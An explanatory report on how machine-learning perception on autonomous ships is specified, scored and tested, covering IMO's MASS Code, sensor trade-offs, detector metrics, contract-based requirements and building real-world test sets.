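# How machine-learning perception on autonomous ships is tested and trusted

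## What the perception module does and why its failures are hard to list

On an autonomous ship, software or people working from shore run key functions such as navigation. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, calls this a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* defines a MASS as a ship that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree", so the term covers both a freighter that software navigates while a crew runs the engine room and a vessel with nobody on board. The Code has applied to cargo ships since 1 July 2026, voluntarily for now, and the master keeps overall responsibility even when ashore, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. Few ships yet operate with no crew, though *New international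 framework to regulate MASS*, from the international federation of shipmasters (IFSMA), notes a growing number of successful trials.

Rule 5 of the international collision regulations, which IMO's *COLREG* page reproduces, requires every ship to keep a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means", and the MASS Code leaves this duty in place for autonomous ships. The purpose is a full appraisal of the situation and of the risk of collision. An officer who notices a white light at night must therefore also work out what carries it, which way it is moving, and whether the two paths will meet.

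On an autonomous ship, the perception module does the first part of the lookout's job by turning sensor data into a list of detected objects. Its core is a detector, a neural network that draws labelled boxes around objects in an image. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers learned from examples.

### One sighting, from sensor to rudder

The MF Estelle, an electric ferry for 24 passengers, began operating in Stockholm in 2023 on a fixed route of about 700 metres. Vision Systems Design's *Norwegian Maritime Company Develops Autonomous Ferry* (2024) lists its equipment as a camera on each side, laser scanners at the front and rear, radar on the roof, and a receiver for other ships' radio identification signals. Suppose a kayaker paddles into the path of a ferry like this one.

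A camera records a frame, which on the Estelle is 2880 by 1860 pixels. The detector takes the frame and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "boat" or "buoy" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software then discards every box that scores below a threshold that the developer chooses.

Next, the situational awareness system links detections over time (tracking) and combines them across sensors (fusion). A box in a camera image gives an object's direction accurately but its distance poorly, so the laser scanner, or lidar, measures distance by timing reflected pulses. *Near-Shore Mapping for Detection and Tracking of Vessels* (Dalhaug, Stahl and colleagues, 2025) describes the lidar part of this work for a Norwegian ferry prototype. The software removes all laser points that fall on mapped land and docks, groups the remaining points into clusters by density, and reduces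 each cluster to a single position. A tracker then matches these positions from scan to scan to estimate where each object is heading.

Tracking also has to cope with flicker. Most detectors treat each frame separately, so a kayak that scores well in one frame can drop below the threshold in the next because of blur, a change of light or a partial obstruction. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video on small computers, keeps a confirmed object on its list through at most two missed frames in a row. In pilot runs with windows of five or eight frames, accuracy fell because outdated boxes stayed on the list. One missed frame may therefore do no harm, but a long run of them can remove a real boat from the traffic picture. Safety depends on the whole encounter, from the first possible sighting to safe passing.

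The collision avoidance system projects the paths of the kayak and the ferry, estimates how close they will come to each other, and picks a course and speed that comply with COLREG. The control system turns that choice into commands for the motors and steering. The Estelle may slow down, or stop and wait until the kayak has passed.

All of this depends on the list of objects. If the detector misses the kayak and no other sensor picks it up, the ferry will hold its course even though the collision avoidance code works as written.

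### What each sensor captures and misses

*Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual shipboard sensors. The table summarizes its findings.

| Sensor | What it provides | What degrades it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible-light camera | Detailed colour images at medium range; best for telling what an object is | Darkness, haze, rain, snow, glare |
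| Thermal camera | Images of emitted heat, by day or night, typically 640 by 512 pixels | Warm backgrounds, heavy rain |
| S-band radar (2–4 GHz) | Long-range detection in bad weather, with range resolution of 10–30 m | Echoes from waves, heavy rain; weak on small targets |
| X-band radar (8–12 GHz) | Finer detail, with range resolution of 1–15 m | Echoes from waves, rain, snow |
| Lidar | 3D shape at short to medium range, accurate to about 2 cm | Rain, snow, haze, strong light, reflections from water |
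| Automatic identification system (AIS) | Name, position, course and speed, broadcast by radio from other ships | Switched-off transponders, false signals, radio interference |

The way sensors are installed on a particular vessel adds further gaps. On one uncrewed boat described in *Context-Aware Sensor Modeling for Asynchronous Multi-Sensor Tracking in Stone Soup* (2026), the radar covered distances from 50 to 1,612 metres but had a 65-degree blind sector astern, and the lidar was reliable only to 50 metres, with weaker coverage out to 80. Neither sensor would have detected a vessel following 200 metres behind the boat.

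Overlapping sensors help when their weaknesses differ. *Adaptive Entropy-Driven Sensor Selection* (2026) describes a marina trial in Cyprus in which shore-mounted lidar located an inflatable boat most accurately at close range, while a camera kept tracking it farther out, where lidar returns dropped off.

For some objects, however, the sensors overlap little. Radar can miss small or low targets, especially among wave echoes or at close range, and AIS shows only vessels with an active transponder. Buoys may have drifted from their charted positions. These points come from MarineLink's *SEA.AI, Anschütz to Integrate Machine Vision into Autonomics Navigation Suite* (2026), a trade report on two companies that sell machine vision and navigation systems, but they agree with the comparison by Liu and colleagues. A swimmer, a kayak or a floating log carries no transponder and returns a faint radar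 echo at best, so beyond lidar's short range, detection depends on the cameras and the neural network that processes their images.

Developers appear to have drawn the same conclusion. *VerifAI* (Stach, Koch and colleagues), a study by a Fraunhofer research centre and Germany's maritime agency, surveyed 18 AI-based products for autonomous ships that were on the market or close to it, and all 18 used colour cameras. Unlike radar and AIS, cameras had no established maritime standard for exchanging data.

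### How developers train and score a detector

To train the network, people first draw boxes or outlines around the objects in thousands of images. A training program then runs the network on these images, measures how far its output differs from the human labels, and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to shrink the difference. The program repeats this many times, without anyone writing rules about hulls, masts or paddles.

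Developers hold back some labelled images for testing. *LaRS* (Žust, Perš and Kristan, 2023), a collection of just over 4,000 labelled scenes from lakes, rivers and seas, uses 65% of them for training, 5% for deciding when to stop training, and 30% for the final test. It keeps all frames from one video sequence in the same group so that the test does not contain near-copies of the training images.

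Dalhaug and colleagues began with a standard detector trained on COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs. It consistently labelled a floating dock as a boat, with confidence scores of up to 80%. They retrained it in three stages, first on COCO images with extra weight on boats, then on pictures taken from a ferry's point of view, and finally on 181 of their own images in which they had deliberately left the docks unlabelled. False alarms on the docks became rarer. The researchers concede that the result could be called over-training, since the detector had in effect learned this particular harbour.

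To score a detector, an evaluator first decides which predicted boxes count as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes, and evaluators commonly accept a box with an IoU of 0.5 or more.

Under this rule, a small position error matters more for a small object. *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with thermal images in which navigational objects had a median size of 8.3 by 18.6 pixels. If a detector places a box of the right size three pixels too far to one side of such an object, the IoU is 5.3 ÷ 11.3, or 0.47, and the detection counts as wrong. The same error on a ship 200 pixels wide gives an IoU of 0.97.

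Suppose a set of images contains ten boats and the detector draws ten boxes. Eight boxes match real boats, and two are false alarms, perhaps a wave crest and a reflection. The detector misses the other two boats.

- Recall is the share of real boats that the detector found: 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8.
- Precision is the share of boxes that were real boats: 8 ÷ (8 + 2) = 0.8.

Both figures depend on the confidence threshold. Suppose the false alarms rank fifth and eighth when the boxes are in order of confidence. A strict threshold that keeps only the top four boxes raises precision to 1.0 but cuts recall to 0.4. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off in one number. Formally it is the area under the curve of precision *p* against recall *r*:

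AP = ∫₀¹ *p*(*r*) d*r*

In the example, each boat found adds one tenth to recall. The evaluator therefore notes the precision at each correct box down the list (1, 1, 1, 1, 0.83, 0.86, 0.78 and 0.80), adds these values and divides by ten, which gives an AP of about 0.73. If both false alarms had come last in the ranking, the AP would have been 0.80, although the recall and precision of the ten boxes as a whole would have been the same. The mean of AP over several object classes is called mAP.

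Published scores need careful reading because the same metric name can refer to different calculations. In the contest that Kiefer and colleagues describe, AP is an average over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, which rewards tightly fitting boxes. The winning entry scored 0.487 on that measure and 0.827 at the single threshold of 0.5. It combined six models and took on the order of 100 seconds per image, which is too slow for a lookout. The organizers' baseline processed about 32 images per second and scored 0.314.

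AP also doesn't measure the consequences of errors. Missing a boat on the horizon lowers the score as much as missing one close to the bow, and mistaking a buoy for a boat can lower the score even though the ship would steer clear of both. Žust and colleagues therefore report additional scores that ignore the class label, because they consider missing an obstacle worse than misnaming it.

### Why nobody can complete the list of failures

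Marine engineers are used to listing failures. A cooling pump can fail to start, leak, lose pressure or seize, and an engineer who goes through its parts can list nearly every failure, with its effects and a suitable alarm. A coded rule is easier still. One with ten yes-or-no inputs has 1,024 possible cases, and a computer can try them all.

A detector does not fit this pattern. IMO defines a failure as the loss of an item's ability to perform its specified function. A detector that misses a kayak has usually lost nothing, because its code and internal numbers are the same as when it found the kayak a second earlier. Its function also isn't specified in terms of pixels. A person understands "find all boats", but nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels are boats, which is why a network has to be trained to find them. Dalhaug and colleagues point out that even a human might mistake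 the floating dock for a boat from a distance.

According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), this lack of specifications makes such systems hard to analyse for safety, because engineers normally rely on specifications to test parts separately and to reason about how they fit together. One partial substitute is a "perception contract", which gives a set of acceptable outputs for each true state of the world. For example, when a boat is 200 metres away, the reported distance must lie between 180 and 220 metres. The contract lets an engineer analyse the rest of the ship without looking inside the network. But someone still has to show that the network satisfies it across the relevant conditions, which brings back the original problem. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that if AI is used to draft the missing requirements,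 a formula can be valid in form and still omit an important exception.

Testing every possible image is not feasible either. One frame from the Estelle's cameras contains about 16 million colour values. With 256 levels for each value, the number of possible frames has more than 38 million digits. Nearly all of these frames are meaningless noise, but those that show a plausible harbour are still far too many to list, so tests can only sample them.

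Sampling is more of a worry because similar images do not always produce similar outputs. Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, tested this by moving images by at most one pixel inside a black frame, which left their content unchanged. For three widely used detectors, AP at the 0.5 threshold was 5.1 to 8.1 points higher with each image's most favourable shift than with its least favourable. In one picture, an animal's label switched between elephant and cow. These differences are extremes, and the detectors are now old. Still, a rolling ship constantly shifts its camera's view by more than a pixel, and passing a test on one image is weaker evidence about nearly identical images than one would expect from testing ordinary machinery under similar conditions.

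Known perception failures have varied causes. In field runs of a small boat that collected floating bottles, *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) links missed detections mostly to long range, low contrast and sun glare that saturated the sensor. Drops of spray on the lens can also distort or hide part of the scene. A widely used set of 15 artificial image faults originally included neither glare nor water drops. *HiKER-SGG* (2024), a study of scene recognition on land, added both along with three other faults, but nothing suggests that the resulting list of 20 is complete.

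Tracking software can miss a kayak beside a quay for reasons that have little to do with image quality. The software usually masks out the land and a strip of water next to it so that piers do not show up as traffic. Dalhaug and colleagues explain that a kayak inside that strip is masked too, and may first be detected on a collision course when the ferry is already close. The obvious remedy is a precise map built from laser scans, but such a map can include moored boats as part of the dock, and the software may then miss one that casts off.

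A ship can also encounter objects that the training images never contained. Boats and ships look enough alike for detectors to learn them well, but buoys, people and animals vary so much that Žust and colleagues compare finding them to anomaly detection, the search for anything that does not belong. Their dataset has a class called "other" for obstacles outside the named categories, but it includes only examples that somebody happened to film.

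Perhaps the most awkward cases are those in which a detector succeeds for the wrong reason. In *Hull First, Wake Second*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that detectors were relying on the long white wake behind a moving boat instead of the hull. They labelled about 10,000 images, some of them aerial, by how visible the wake was. One popular detector, YOLO11-m, scored an average precision (AP) of 57.3 overall but 45.5 on vessels with little or no wake. These are the slow and stationary boats, which a ferry meets constantly near a dock. The overall score did not reveal this weakness, which the researchers found because they already suspected the cause and had added the labels needed to check it.

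### Narrowing the task, and three words for checking it

Developers can make the problem smaller by restricting the system to a stated set of waters, weather, light, traffic and speeds, called its operational design domain. Under the MASS Code, this domain should be based on a risk assessment and include limits such as geographical boundaries and maximum wind speed and wave height, as well as foreseeable equipment faults. Each autonomous system has its own domain, and the ship has an "operational envelope" that covers all of them.

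The developers of a ferry restricted to one crossing in daylight can ignore icebergs and ocean swell, which it will not meet, but they must still account for low sun, wet lenses and unfamiliar craft, which all occur within those limits. The Code also expects a system to detect whether current conditions are within its domain. An instrument can measure wind speed, but none can measure whether a scene resembles the training images. Stach and colleagues would have manufacturers declare the range of inputs and outputs for each component. This works well for a radar distance, but the permitted range of every camera pixel is 0 to 255, which is of almost no use to an auditor.

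IMO defines verification as testing to prove that a system meets its technical requirements at a particular stage of development. Validation is testing to prove that the system is effective, dependable and safe in real operations, including abnormal and adverse ones. A detector passes a verification test if it reaches an agreed recall on an agreed set of images at the detection range the ship requires. The same detector may well fail validation if those images contained no kayaks and the harbour has many of them.

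The Code does not define assurance. Engineers generally use the word for the wider task of building justified confidence that a system is safe enough, which usually ends in a structured argument called a safety case. To assure a network that detects pedestrians, for example, developers have to show that it reaches a required level of safety-related performance in a defined operating environment, according to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025).

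## Setting the performance the module must reach

The usual safety goal for an autonomous ship is to be at least as safe as a ship with a human crew. The Finnish research institute VTT used this goal in 2023 when it set out to define minimum requirements for an electronic lookout. The goal is too general to test a module against, so someone first has to work out how far away the module must detect a boat, how accurately it must report the boat's position, and how often it may miss one.

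### Dividing the goal among the modules

Contract-based design is one way to turn the goal for the ship into requirements for its parts. Each module gets a contract that states what it guarantees about its output and which assumptions about its inputs and surroundings must hold for that guarantee to apply. *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification* (Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to a passenger ferry that follows a fixed path and avoids collisions by changing its speed.

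The ferry as a whole guarantees a safe minimum distance to obstacles. The researchers looked for ways the motion planner, this ferry's collision avoidance system, could break that guarantee, for instance by ordering too high a speed, and traced each one to possible causes. Where the cause was wrong information about an obstacle, they added an assumption to the planner's contract and a matching guarantee to the situational awareness system's contract. The table gives the main contracts in simplified form.

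| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Motion planner | A valid route and safe distance; data on obstacles and on the ferry itself within an agreed accuracy; a ferry that moves as ordered, within an agreed accuracy | Orders that keep the ferry in a safe state, allowing for those inaccuracies |
| Situational awareness system | Certain properties and behaviours of obstacles at that location | Current and predicted position, speed, heading and size of obstacles, within an agreed accuracy |
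| Positioning system | A desired position and speed to aim for | Movement to that state, within an agreed accuracy |

With contracts like these, a developer can replace a camera or retrain a detector and check the new version against its contract before testing the whole ferry again. The planner must not rely on better data than the situational awareness system guarantees. If a module falls short, the developer has to either improve it or relax its contract and adjust the modules that depend on it.

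The contracts refer to "agreed accuracy" throughout but give no figures for it, although Glomsrud and colleagues note that a guarantee must be exact and quantitative before anyone can test it. They also leave the internals of the situational awareness system for later, so the perception module does not yet have its own contract.

A contract's assumptions need as much attention as its guarantees. If the situational awareness contract assumes that every obstacle is at least 5 m long, it does not cover a shorter kayak, and the ferry could run the kayak down even though every module met its contract. Developers therefore have to compare the assumptions with the operational profile, which describes how often each condition occurs in service.

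### Detection distance and image size

If two vessels approach head-on, each at 10 knots (5.1 m/s), the gap between them shrinks by about 10.3 m every second. If the module detects the other vessel at 500 m, about 49 seconds remain before they meet. In that time the tracker has to confirm the object, the collision avoidance system has to choose a manoeuvre, and the ship has to carry it out.

How long the manoeuvre takes depends on how the ship handles. A developer can simulate the encounter many times, starting the turn a little later each time, until the vessels pass too close to each other. Suppose the simulations show that the turn must begin no later than 30 seconds before the meeting point. The vessels are then 309 m apart, so the module has about 19 seconds after the 500 m mark to produce a firm detection.

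The other vessel's speed and manoeuvrability also matter, according to Autosea's *Requirements to object detection of autonomous navigation systems based on ship maneuverability* (2018), an outline for a Norwegian research project. The safe detection distance therefore changes from one encounter to the next. One way to allow for this is to specify a time instead of a distance. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a car's emergency braking system, requires the detector to identify a pedestrian whenever radar data indicate a collision in less than four seconds. The developers checked this threshold against braking distances at different speeds.

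Shipping already has at least one numerical detection requirement. IMO's *Performance standards for night vision equipment for high-speed craft* covers equipment installed since July 2002. Under starlight with no moon or clouds, the equipment should have at least a 90% probability of detecting a black metal target at 600 m or more. The target is 1.5 m long, rises 0.5 m above the water, and represents hazards such as floating logs, oil drums and small unlit boats. ISO (2020) combined the IMO text with test methods.

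The standard specifies an object, a distance, a probability and the viewing conditions, and a requirement for a neural network needs all four. But the standard does not say whether the 90% probability applies to a single look or to a whole approach. The difference may matter little for equipment that shows a navigator a continuous picture, but it matters a great deal for a detector that processes each frame separately.

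Whether a camera can support detection at 500 m depends first on how many pixels the boat covers. For an object near the centre of the image, the width in pixels is

*w* = *fW* / *Z*

where *W* is the object's real width, *Z* is its distance, and *f* is the camera's focal length expressed in pixels. To find *f*, divide half the image width by the tangent of half the viewing angle. If each of the MF Estelle's four cameras has a 90-degree view, which is an assumption, its 2,880-pixel-wide image gives *f* = 1,440 ÷ tan 45° = 1,440 pixels. A boat that shows 5 m of its length therefore spans 14 pixels at 500 m and 7 pixels at 1,000 m.

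| Distance | Time left, head-on at 10 knots each | 5 m boat, side-on | Same boat, bow-on (2 m wide) | Kayak, bow-on (0.6 m wide) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 97 s | 7 pixels | 3 pixels | 1 pixel |
| 500 m | 49 s | 14 pixels | 6 pixels | 2 pixels |
| 250 m | 24 s | 29 pixels | 12 pixels | 3 pixels |
| 100 m | 10 s | 72 pixels | 29 pixels | 9 pixels |

A boat on a head-on course shows only its width, so in the worked example it would span about 6 pixels at 500 m. *Challenges in Close-Proximity Safe and Seamless Operation of Manned and Unmanned Aircraft* (2022) classes objects below 32 by 32 pixels as small and describes detectors' performance on them as poor. By that measure, the boat counts as small until it is 90 m away, less than nine seconds before the vessels meet.

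Detectors have improved since 2022, but Liu and colleagues still list detecting small objects among the open challenges. More accurate detectors can also be slower. The winner of the 2026 thermal-image contest needed about 100 seconds for one image, and in that time these two vessels would come a kilometre closer together.

Developers can also change the camera. A lens with a 30-degree view raises *f* to about 5,370 pixels, and the bow-on boat then spans 21 pixels at 500 m. The ferry would need twelve such cameras to cover every direction, or a way to point one camera at the right place.

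When a ship covers only a few pixels, the module may detect it without being able to tell what kind it is. *WUTDet* (2026), a collection of about 100,000 images for ship detection, puts all ships into a single class for this reason, and also on the grounds that ship type matters little for avoiding collisions. But type sometimes matters. Under COLREG, a power-driven vessel must normally keep clear of a sailing vessel, so the system needs to know the type before it chooses a manoeuvre. A developer could reasonably require detection at one distance and classification at a shorter one.

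### How accurate the reported position must be

Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025) measured how a collision avoidance system behaves as the information it receives gets worse. Their paper, *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements*, offers a way to fill in the missing accuracy figure.

Their simulator runs in a closed loop. At each time step it takes the true position, speed and heading of the other ship, adds a random error to the position, and passes the result to the collision avoidance system, which chooses a course. A model of a ferry's steering and propulsion then moves the ferry, and its new position feeds into the next step. The researchers drew the errors from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and raised its standard deviation in steps. For each standard deviation, they ran 1,000 simulations of a head-on meeting and 1,000 of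 a crossing.

In the crossing, the average distance at the closest point fell from 358 m without noise to about 330 m once the standard deviation of the noise reached 8 m. In the head-on meeting, it fell only when the standard deviation exceeded 15 m, from 374 m to about 365 m. The results also varied more from run to run as the noise increased.

The ship also changed course more often in the crossing. Without noise, it made about seven course changes of more than 10 degrees, compared with about three in the head-on meeting, and noise raised both figures. Under COLREG, a ship should make few and obvious manoeuvres so that other crews can tell what it is doing. Løvoll and colleagues think the seven changes probably reflect a weakness in their algorithm, and they call the 10-degree threshold somewhat arbitrary.

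To get a requirement from such results, a developer sets the smallest acceptable passing distance and finds the largest position error at which the ship still keeps that distance. The developer would use the distance exceeded in, say, 999 out of 1,000 runs rather than the average, because the closest passes cause the collisions.

The numbers themselves are not suitable for a contract. The simulation had no wind, waves, currents or coastline, and the study covered only two kinds of encounter and few ship types. Its Gaussian noise was not based on measurements from any sensor or tracker. Real errors are often harder to remove than Gaussian noise, because if a camera's estimate of a boat's distance is wrong in one frame, it will probably be wrong in the same way in the next, and a tracker cannot average that out.

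The pixel formula gives a rough idea of how large camera errors could be. Suppose the software knows that a boat is 5 m long and uses its width in the image to estimate how far away it is. At 500 m, a bounding box that is one pixel too narrow puts the boat 37 m too far away. This error is several times the noise that shortened the passing distance in the simulated crossing.

The choice of a minimum passing distance can matter more than the noise. *Declarative ship arenas under favourable conditions*, which includes a simulated case study of a passenger ship, treats passing distances under half a nautical mile (926 m) as potentially dangerous. By that standard, every average passing distance in the DNV experiment was too short, even with perfect information. A small ferry in a harbour could not stay that far from other traffic, so each operation has to set and justify its own minimum.

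Developers can also try to make the collision avoidance system more tolerant of errors. *Robust decision making for the reactive collision avoidance of autonomous ships* (2024) trained the decision-making software of a simulated container ship on lidar measurements with different amounts of noise, and also gave the software the noise level. The case study had only one obstacle, which did not move.

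Neither experiment shows what happens when an object disappears from the traffic picture. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) tested this in simulations of one car following another on a highway. When the car in front vanished from the perception output for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. The crashes came after the car had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. Ships have more time to react than cars, but a ship's tracker that loses a boat and finds it again also has to re-estimate the boat's course. The module therefore needs a requirement on gaps in tracking as well as one on position accuracy.

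### Why average precision is a poor requirement

A contract requirement such as "a mean average precision of at least 0.8" is convenient because developers already calculate that score, but it is poorly suited to the purpose. The score covers a range of confidence thresholds, while a ship in service uses only one, and it gives distant boats as much weight as close ones.

In a road-traffic example from *EPSM* (2025), a car approaches an intersection while another vehicle comes from the left on a collision course, and the car's perception system never detects the other vehicle. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 throughout because the system detects most other objects correctly. A safety score that takes distance into account drops from 0.74 to 0.04 as the two vehicles converge. *EPSM* constructed the example to show that the two scores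 can diverge. Performance and safety scores usually agree, as the paper notes, but a safety requirement has to cover the cases where they don't.

The standard measures also ignore the direction of an error. A box placed 2 m too far from a car overlaps a truck's true position as much as one placed 2 m too near, but only the first error could lead the car to brake too late. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use a score that rises when the predicted box fully covers the object as seen from the vehicle, and falls when the box is farther away than the object. In an earlier simulation study, they compared several scores with the collision rate. The correlation was 0.699 for mean average precision and 0.925 for a combined score that included their own measure, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

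The researchers tested, on cars, a score they had designed themselves, so the size of the difference may not carry over to ships. But Liao and colleagues also used a related measure to train a driving system, and the system's collision rate fell by nearly 30%, which suggests the idea is useful beyond scoring.

A simpler remedy is to score only the objects that are close enough to matter. *1st Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2023* (2022) reports results for a "danger zone" around a small uncrewed boat, defined as the area the boat could reach within ten seconds at 1.5 m/s, a radius of 15 m. The two vessels closing at 10.3 m/s would cover that distance in about a second and a half, so each ship needs a zone that matches its own speed and handling. Recall inside such a zone, at the threshold the ship will use, is a much better requirement than average precision. However, it is still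 measured frame by frame rather than over the whole encounter in which a collision could happen.

### From missed frames to missed encounters

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* works through the conversion from encounters to frames for an aircraft system that warns pilots about no-entry signs on the ground. Under the safety assessment, the system may miss a sign in at most 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, and the system has to detect the sign from within 85 m. The aircraft travels 46 m during the pilot's three-second reaction and another 20 m while braking, which leaves little more than a second for detection. The software confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least 6 of 12 successive images.

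A failure therefore means seven or more misses in 12 images. If *p* is the chance of a miss in any one image, and misses are independent of each other, the chance of failure is

P(failure) = Σᵢ₌₇¹² C(12, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The result stays within the allowance as long as *p* is no higher than about 0.124. The paper rounds this down to 0.1, so the detector needs a recall of at least 0.9 per image. At exactly 0.9, the formula gives a failure rate of about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of what the safety assessment allows.

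By the same reasoning, a ship's detector with 90% recall would almost never lose a boat for long. At ten frames per second, the chance of missing it for two seconds, or 20 frames in a row, would be 0.1²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion.

But misses are not independent. Successive frames show the same boat in the same light against the same background, so whatever made the detector miss it in the first frame is probably still present in the twentieth. If the detector has never learned to recognize a certain type of boat, it will miss that boat in every frame until the collision. Suppose that one encounter in 100 involves such a boat, and that recall is 91% on all the others. Overall recall is still 90%, so the detector meets the per-image requirement, but it misses the boat entirely in one encounter in 100, which is 50 times the rate allowed in the aircraft example.

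*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* acknowledges that video frames are not independent. It argues that the formula can be used to set the requirement, but not to show that a system meets that requirement. Developers therefore have to test on real sequences of frames and count how many encounters the system misses.

Counting encounters instead of frames can also make a detector look better. *AirTrack* (Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues, 2022) tested a camera system that helps drones avoid other aircraft. The system found the other aircraft in fewer than half of the frames (a recall of 0.46 to 0.48) but detected 95 to 96% of encounters. An encounter counted as detected if the system had tracked the aircraft for three seconds before it came within 2,000 feet (610 m). Many of the missed frames presumably came early, when the aircraft looked tiny and there was still plenty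 of time to avoid it. About 80% of the aircraft in the data appeared above the horizon, where the sky is an easier background than waves or a crowded shoreline.

Ghosh and colleagues explain that the aviation standard for small drones already requires a system to have a probability of more than 95% of tracking the other aircraft at a given distance, and to estimate the distance with an error of no more than 15%. The standard doesn't mention frames or average precision.

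A requirement can also limit how many frames in a row the module may miss an object. In the road example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive missed frames, and five more misses lead to a crash. The system's developers would need to show that a run of 14 misses is sufficiently rare. They cannot show this from recall alone, because scattered misses and one long run can produce the same recall.

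The requirement must also limit false alarms, since a detector that reports a boat everywhere never misses one. At ten frames per second, four cameras produce 144,000 frames an hour, so one false box per 1,000 frames would mean 144 false boxes an hour. Requiring several detections in a row removes many of these but delays the detection of real objects. *Below Horizon Aircraft Detection Using Deep Learning for Vision-Based Sense and Avoid* (2019) measured this trade-off on head-on encounters between aircraft. False alarms disappeared completely only when the system required detections in 31 successive frames, and it then detected aircraft at 1,560 m on average. Requiring fewer frames gave longer detection distances but more false alarms. Requiring more frames will not remove persistent false alarms, such as those from one ferry's detector, which kept labelling a floating dock as a boat.

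The permitted rate of missed encounters has to come from the safety goal. Suppose a ferry meets 10,000 boats a year, and its operator and the authorities accept one collision in 100 years because of missed detections. Suppose also that one missed encounter in 100 would end in a collision, because the other boat usually gives way or a supervisor steps in. The module may then miss one encounter in 10,000, or about one a year. The one-in-100 figure is the hardest to justify, and it strongly affects the result. If it were one in ten, the module could miss only one encounter in 100,000. Demonstrating either rate takes a very large number of encounters.

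In the worked example, the contract could then require the module to have a confirmed detection of the other vessel by the time it is 309 m away, in at least 9,999 out of 10,000 encounters within the operational design domain. The contract could also limit position error and false alarms per hour. It should set a separate distance and detection rate for each type of object. With a single overall rate, the module could miss every swimmer and still pass if swimmers made up fewer than one in 10,000 encounters.

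## Building a test set of real recordings for each sensor

To check a requirement that differs by object type and distance, a developer needs a test set of real recordings and a reliable list of the objects that were present.

### Deciding what to record

The conditions to cover come from the operational design domain. For a harbour ferry, a developer might break them down like this.

| Condition | Example levels | How to log it |
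|---|---|---|
| Object type | Ship, leisure boat, kayak, swimmer, buoy, debris | Note each object while recording |
| Range | Under 100 m, 100–250 m, 250–500 m, over 500 m | GPS receiver on the object, radar or lidar |
| Apparent size | Under 10 pixels wide, 10–32, over 32 | Width of the labelled box |
| Light | Day, low sun, dusk, night | Time and position of the sun |
| Visibility | Clear, haze or rain, fog | Visibility meter |
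| Sea state | Calm, moderate, rough | Wave buoy or the ship's motion sensor |
| Background | Open water, shoreline, quay with moored boats | Map position and camera direction |

The list should have separate entries for range and apparent size because a distant ship and a nearby kayak can cover the same number of pixels. It should also include whether a boat is moving, since Wang and colleagues found that detectors rely partly on wakes.

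Even without apparent size, these levels give 2,592 combinations. Recording thirty different objects for each combination would mean finding almost 78,000 objects. Developers therefore cover each level on its own and add the combinations that look most dangerous, such as a kayak in front of a quay in low sun.

Trials may not encounter the weather and traffic that a test set needs. *Development of a Sensor Testbed for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ship Situational Awareness*, by Gash, Murrant and Mills, describes Canadian trials that were meant to include ice-covered water and congested ports. The test areas stayed free of significant ice, and the team made no recordings when a port was busy. After trials in 2024 and 2025, the team still needed recordings at night and in fog, rain and heavy seas, the conditions in which the sensors are most likely to perform poorly.

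Recording for longer helps only up to a point, because some types of vessel seldom appear. Two vessels collected more than 10,000 hours of video on the Kiel Fjord in Germany, according to *Towards Certifiable Autonomous Local Public Transport on Waterways* (Schümann, 2025). The team selected 50,000 images, about one for every 12 minutes of video, to cover varied traffic, weather and times of day, but dredgers were still rare. The shortage of leisure boats is more worrying for a ferry. *RampWatch*, a collection of footage from boat ramps, reports that existing datasets underrepresent leisure boats and that standard detectors perform poorly on them.

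Developers can stage situations they are unlikely to encounter by chance. For Autoferry's *Maritime Sensor Fusion Benchmark Dataset*, a Norwegian team sailed known vessels around a small ferry prototype in nine planned scenarios. In one, a leisure boat approached directly behind a research ship, which hid the boat from the sensors until the ship turned away.

### Writing the labelling rules

Two people may label the same scene differently unless written rules settle the doubtful cases. Under the *WUTDet* rules, annotators box only the visible part of a partly hidden ship. Several annotators labelled the images and cross-checked the results, and experts then inspected a random sample.

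Inconsistent labels can affect a score more than the choice of detector. In the thermal-image contest that Kiefer and colleagues describe, the organizers labeled wind turbines inconsistently. The third-placed team gained 0.027 in average precision by correcting its training labels, which was more than the 0.018 gap between first and third place.

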